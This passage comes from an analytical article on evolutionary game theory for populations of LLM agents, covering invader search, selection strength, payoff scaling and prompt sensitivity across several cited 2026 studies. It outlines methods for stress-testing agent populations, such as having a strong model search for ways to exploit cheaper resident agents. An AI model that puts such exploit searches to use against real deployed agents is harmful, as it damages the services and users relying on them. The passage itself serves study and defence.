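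One practical way to find new invaders is to have a language model write them as programs, as in *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026). A program written against a single opponent may be very effective against it but brittle against others. That brittleness is a drawback in a tournament but not in this test, because a rare invader meets almost only residents. The test does not show whether the invader would last.

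An approximate search can prove that a norm is unsafe by finding an exploiter, but if it finds none, the norm could still be unsafe because a better search might find one.

The search can also make an invader look stronger than it is. If twenty candidates are equally good, the one that scores highest will look about 1.9 standard errors better than it really is. Researchers should therefore play new games with the chosen invader. They should then resample those games by repeatedly drawing from them at random, with repeats allowed, recalculating the payoffs, and counting how often the invader still beats the residents. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* resampled its payoffs, but only for its own three types of agent. Resampling measures the effect of luck in the games that researchers played, but not how a fourth type would perform.

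### How strongly payoffs drive copying

Even with the right types in the table, the prediction depends on how readily users switch to whatever earns more. Willis and colleagues' simulated users followed what is known as the Fermi rule, copying a peer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the peer's lead and β is the strength of selection. Suppose that a newcomer's payoff always differs from everyone else's by 0.1 points, in a population of twelve:

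| | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A user copies a peer who earns 0.1 more | 52.5% | 73% |
| A user copies a peer who earns 0.1 less | 47.5% | 27% |
| A lone newcomer that earns 0.1 more takes over | 14% | 63% |
| A lone newcomer that earns 0.1 less takes over | 4.5% | 0.001% |

By luck alone, a newcomer would have an 8% chance of taking over. With the same payoffs, a slightly worse type has about half that chance under weak selection and almost none under strong selection.

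Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, because the copying rule depends only on their product. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used this to compare theory with the behaviour of five commercial models. In the theoretical model, 100 agents played ten-round games with a 5% error rate and chose among constant defection, unconditional cooperation, Tit for Tat and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. When payoffs were tiny, copying was nearly random and each strategy dominated the population about a quarter of the time. Larger payoffs favoured defectors. In the replicator equation, by contrast, larger payoffs only move the population faster along the same path.

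The researchers then had each model play ten-round games against itself at ten payoff scales and in five languages, for a total of 10,000 games. They matched each agent's moves to the most similar of the four strategies.

| Payoffs multiplied by | 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant defection, in theory | 27% | 61% | 97% | 100% |
| Play resembling constant defection, all models | 44% | 28% | 27% | 28% |
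| Cooperation by Grok 4.20 | 27% | 81% | 88% | 87% |
| Cooperation by GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 58% | 63% | 65% |
| Cooperation by Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79% | 77% | 75% | 68% |
| Cooperation by Qwen3-235B | 48% | 42% | 42% | 41% |
| Cooperation by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 45% | 44% | 40% |

Overall, the models defected less as payoffs grew, the opposite of what the theory predicts for a population. Grok and GPT account for most of this drop, and the other three models were slightly less cooperative at the largest payoff scale than at the smallest. This result doesn't refute the theory, because the theory describes users choosing among strategies, and the models in the experiment never copied anyone else's.

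The more important finding is that the scale affected play at all, because multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change the game's incentives. A payoff table measured with prizes of 3 and 5 points may be wrong for agents that bargain over hundredths of a dollar. Most of the change happened below a scale of 1, so quoting prices in cents instead of dollars could conceivably make some agents more cooperative.

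### When "selfish" agents cooperate more

In many of the experiments, researchers create exploiters by adding a line to the prompt and assume that the model will follow it. Han and colleagues told some agents "You are cooperative" and others "You are selfish". At the two smallest payoff scales, where no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini followed the instruction, with "cooperative" agents cooperating 21 and 22 percentage points more than "selfish" ones, while GPT's behavior barely changed. Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when told they were selfish, by 68 points in Qwen's case.

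The prompt described the game as a criminal interrogation, so some models may have taken "cooperative" to mean helping the police. That might explain the results for Qwen and Grok, but not why Claude and Gemini changed direction with the size of the payoffs. In any case, anyone who relied on the labels would have misidentified the invaders.

Reciprocity was weak too. In all five models, an agent's next move depended more on its own last move than on its partner's, although the difference was small for Claude. Qwen was slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated. An agent that reciprocates weakly may cooperate with its own copy for ten rounds and still keep cooperating with a defector.

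### Cooperation out of habit

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether models adapt to their partners and incentives, without assigning the models attitudes. Six players each started with 40 units and could put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reached 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, a catastrophe wiped out everyone's remaining units with probability p, which the researchers varied from 0 to 1. An equal share of the target is 20 units each, or 2 per round. The group does best by contributing exactly 120 units if p is above one half, and nothing if p is below it.

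The study covered 3,950 games. Some were played by six copies of one model, some by one model with five scripted partners, and some by groups that mixed two models. For each model, the table shows how much it contributed in total when there was no risk, how often groups of six copies reached the target across all risk levels, and how much it contributed alongside five partners who never gave anything.

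| Model | Contributed at zero risk | Own groups reaching target | Contributed with five free-riders | Of which after the target was out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 13.8 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 29.9 | 12.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 30.7 | 11.1 |

Four of the five models contributed even when there was no catastrophe to prevent, which helped nobody. Four also contributed about the same amount at every positive level of risk. Claude, Gemini and GPT usually answered correctly when the researchers asked them in separate calls which of two plans had the higher average payoff, yet their contributions hardly changed.

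The best response to five free-riders is to contribute nothing. The models didn't know that their partners were scripted, so some early contributions were reasonable. Once the target was out of reach, Claude, Gemini and GPT almost completely stopped contributing, but Qwen and Grok continued. The models made the best possible choice in only 186 of the 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 that choice was the equal share they tended to contribute anyway.

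This weakens the evidence from groups of identical agents. Gemini's perfect record would look the same whether it was carefully protecting the group or just dividing 120 by 60. The habit also nearly disappeared at zero risk when the researchers added that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered. Claude's contribution fell from about 20 units to 0.3 and Gemini's to 1.4, though both still gave about 20 units whenever there was some risk. The study tried only one wording of this instruction, but users of a commercial agent might well write something similar.

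### One late defector, two predictions

Mixed groups in the same study show that the effect of a newcomer depends heavily on which agents it joins. Groups of six Gemini agents reached the target in all 60 games at the three risk levels used for mixed groups. When a Qwen agent replaced one of them, the groups succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen typically contributed 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left the pool just short. A group that contributes exactly what it needs can fail because of a single missing contribution. Groups of Claude or Grok agents, which usually contributed more than necessary, still reached the target every time with a Qwen agent among them.

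At 90% risk, the lone Qwen agent earned 9.5 units on average and its five Gemini partners 9.2, while Gemini agents in groups of their own earned 20. In a population of six, users can compare Qwen only with the partners it has harmed. Huynh and colleagues calculated that one Qwen agent would have a 26% chance of taking over such a population, compared with 17% by luck alone. In a population of 30 that forms groups at random, its chance was practically zero. At that level of risk, adding a seventh agent to the population of six was enough to change the model favoured in the long run from Qwen to Gemini.

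The results also depended on selection strength (β). With six agents and 90% risk, Qwen dominated the population 27% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99% of the time at β = 10. As β rose between those values, the predicted rate of reaching the target fell from 67% to 1%. These β values aren't comparable with those in Willis and colleagues' simulation, because payoffs ranged from 0 to 40 here and from 0 to 1 in theirs.

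The choice of models made a large difference too. With 50% risk and β = 1, a population of six that could draw on all five models would reach the target 28% of the time. Leaving Qwen out raised this to 85%. The researchers resampled their games 1,000 times and the favoured model stayed the same in at least 93% of the samples, but this check doesn't test how much the results depend on which models were included.

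### Games the models have read about

The Prisoner's Dilemma appears in many textbooks and articles, so a model may recognise it and repeat what it has read. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, tested this on four older open-weight models. The three larger ones, with 32 to 72 billion parameters, cooperated in every round of a 50-round game. When the researchers renamed the moves Circle and Square, these models no longer cooperated steadily. On six randomly generated dilemmas with neutral names, they cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time.

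The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, almost always defected in the named game. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also examined its internal activity layer by layer. They found a strong lean towards cooperation in the late layers, which the final layer mostly cancelled. This lean appeared only when the prompt contained the words "Cooperate" and "Defect".

When Llama 3 8B played any of the larger models, both defected almost throughout. The study calls this contagion and warns that a single such agent makes cooperation collapse. But the result is reassuring about invasion, because a rare defector would not spread among the larger models. They responded to defection by defecting, so Llama can have earned no more than about 1.3 points per round from them, while they earned 3 from each other. The main concern is that they may cooperate only when the game uses familiar words, which a real service wouldn't use.

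Researchers can disguise the game. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) leaves it unnamed and calls the two moves blue and yellow. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026) cites work by Tewolde and colleagues in which models consistently defected in one-round dilemmas after the researchers removed loaded wording.

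A better check is to change the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) did this with twelve small open-weight models playing the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally, both get nothing if the offer is rejected. In the altered version, a player who rejected an offer received 40 points, so it should have rejected anything less. Only one model set its threshold at 40, and it was the only one trained to reason. Qwen3-32B instead rejected offers of up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37, which matches the usual human threshold of about a third.

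Prompt details that carry no information can also change how much a model cooperates. Listing the two moves in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in one of the models Bin Tareaf tested. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) described the same payoff-maximising character to GPT-5.2 in different layouts, and its cooperation rate changed by up to 76 points. The same change in layout shifted another model's rate by 1 point.

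Most such changes have no clear effect. In Bin Tareaf's tests, rearranging the same information had a clear effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing what the agents were told had a clear effect in 56 of 111. Both studies are mainly about whether AI agents can stand in for people in social science, but the agents' sensitivity to prompts also matters for deployed agents, because every user writes a different prompt. One model could therefore supply both the residents and the invaders without anyone intending it.

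### From test games to real services

The strongest models of late 2026 are considerably more capable than the ones in these experiments. This matters less if large populations run on cheap models. Huynh and colleagues chose theirs because a company might plausibly deploy such models in large numbers. But an invasion can start with only a few agents, so their owner could afford a much better model than the residents use. The most relevant test would have the strongest available model look for ways to exploit a population of cheap ones.

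A real service also doesn't come with a payoff table. AI crawlers have overloaded code-hosting sites, as Willis and colleagues mention, but that damage alone doesn't show an invasion. In an invasion, aggressive crawlers would spread because their operators did better than the operators of restrained ones.

An operator could measure much of what the models assume. Its records would show how often the same two agents deal with each other again, which gives w, and how often agents fail to do what they agreed. The operator could also use them to estimate β roughly. If two set-ups are equally common and one earns d more, the Fermi rule implies e^(βd) switches to the better one for every switch away from it. If 60 users switch to it for every 40 who leave, and it earns 0.5 more, β is ln(1.5)/0.5, or about 0.8. Users also switch for other reasons, such as price or advertising, so the operator would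 need to compare set-ups that are otherwise similar.

With those figures, the operator could copy its residents into a closed test market with the same wording and prices that real users see, and search there for an invader before someone else finds one.
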